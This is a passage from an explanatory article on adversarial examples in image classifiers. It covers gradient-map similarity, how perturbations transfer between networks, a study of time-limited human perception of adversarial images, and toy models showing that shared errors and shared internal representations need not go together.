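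where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of non-zero entries in the two maps, and only places where both are non-zero count as agreements or disagreements. Suppose each map has 100,000 non-zero entries, with 36,000 agreements and 34,000 disagreements. The similarity is then 0.02.

Two networks' similarity score does not rise just because both ignore the background, since shared zeros add nothing to the numerator. The positive similarity between robust networks therefore means they tend to agree on the direction of harmful changes, not just on where the object is.

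A similarity near zero is harder to interpret. Two maps of 150,528 independent random signs, one for each pixel value in a typical photograph, would usually have a similarity within about 0.003 of zero. By that standard, a similarity of 0.02 would be far more than chance, though it would be hard to distinguish from zero on a colour chart. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, however, so the range expected by chance is wider. The slopes at the original photograph are also a poor guide to what happens further away, as with the nearly perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues measured.

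Two networks can also agree often on the wrong class when very few examples transfer between them. In the test with a limit of 4, ordinary ResNet-50's examples fooled an ordinary Swin on 18 of 500 photographs. If both networks had given the same wrong class for 14 of the 18, conditional agreement would have been 78%, but the same-mistake ratio would have been 2.8%. The study does not report the wrong classes, so the actual agreement is unknown.

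Waseda and colleagues found the highest agreement rates mostly among convolutional networks on datasets with ten classes, while the July 2026 study compared a ResNet with newer designs, including two transformers, on ImageNet. The study's results are good evidence that small perturbations rarely transfer between ordinary networks this different, but they don't show which mistakes the networks make when a perturbation does transfer.

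### Do people make the same mistakes?

The human visual system differs from an image classifier far more than any two networks do from each other. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether people share any of the networks' sensitivities. They made each adversarial example for ten convolutional networks at once, and gave each network a first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32, twice the usual limit.

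The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a random pattern that cut short any further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The images came in three versions:

- the original photograph;
- the photograph with a perturbation towards the other class;
- the photograph with the same perturbation flipped upside down.

The flipped version tests for general damage because it contains almost the same amount and kind of noise, but in a pattern that no longer matches the picture. The table shows how many people did worse on the adversarial images than on each of the other versions.

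| Choice | People tested | Less accurate than on originals | Less accurate than on flipped versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Across the three tasks, 61 of 91 people (67%) were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the flipped ones. If the perturbation's direction had no effect, the share would have been about half. The difference in average accuracy was clear for cats and dogs and for the vegetables ($p < 0.001$), but borderline for spiders and snakes ($p = 0.05$).

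A second test comes closer to measuring whether people make the same mistake as the networks. Elsayed and colleagues showed people an image from neither class, such as an aeroplane, perturbed by up to 40 towards "cat" or "dog". People had to choose one of the two, so every answer was wrong. This is a human version of conditional agreement, with a chance level of 50%. In all three tasks, people chose the attacker's class significantly more often than chance. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for the vegetables. It was significant for quick answers but not for slow ones.

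The flipped images also help show how much general damage the perturbations do. The adversarial images fooled two networks not used in the attack between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped perturbations changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. Even a change of 32 per pixel therefore does little general damage if its pattern does not match the image. The studies of adversarially trained source models could use the same control to measure how much of the transfer at a limit of 16 comes from damage.

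People who looked for longer generally recognised the right object. The perturbations may also have added faint but genuine traces of the other class, for instance by changing edges and textures. If so, people and networks are both sensitive to real visual features. The experiment provides little evidence about the much smaller perturbations that exploit details of a single network, because the researchers selected for patterns that worked on ten networks at once.

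### From shared errors to shared representations

The experiments with people and with hand-designed features show that systems with very different internals can respond to the same perturbation. A shared error suggests that both models' answers depend on the same pattern in the input. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, therefore can't infer from the error alone where or how either model represents that pattern.

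Two models can even compute exactly the same function with different internal representations. Suppose the first turns an input $x$ into a list of internal values $h = Wx$ and gives the score $v \cdot h$. The second rotates those internal values by $R$ and rotates the output weights to match:

$$h' = RWx, \qquad \text{score} = (Rv) \cdot h'$$

Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product, so the two models give every input the same score. Any adversarial example that fools one model therefore fools the other, with the same wrong answer.

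Now suppose that an attacker changes the internal values directly instead of the input. The best attack of length $\epsilon$ on the first model is $-\epsilon v/\|v\|$, which lowers its score by $\epsilon\|v\|$. Adding the same numbers to the second model's internal values lowers its score by only

$$\epsilon \|v\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $Rv$. With 512 internal values and a random rotation, $\cos\theta$ is typically about 0.04 in size and as likely to be negative as positive. The attack would have almost no effect, or would even raise the score slightly.

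Attacks on inputs can therefore transfer where attacks on internal representations fail, because two models receive the same pixels but may use different internal coordinates. A failed internal attack does not prove that the models use different features. In this example, someone who knew $R$ could rotate the internal attack to work perfectly on the second model. Real networks rarely differ by an exact rotation, so a fair test would first have to estimate how one network's internal values correspond to the other's. Networks fine-tuned from the same starting weights are more likely to have similar coordinates.

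The inference also fails in the other direction, because two models can have identical internal representations without being fooled by the same attack. Suppose both models have the same two internal values, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and an attacker can change both. On ordinary images, $h_1$ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and $h_2$ is close to 0. One model uses the score $h_1 + 3h_2$ and the other uses $h_1 - 3h_2$, so both are accurate. For an image from the first class, the best attack of length 0.5 on the first model lowers its score from 1 to −0.58, which changes its answer. The same attack raises the second model's score to 2.26, making it more confident in the right answer.
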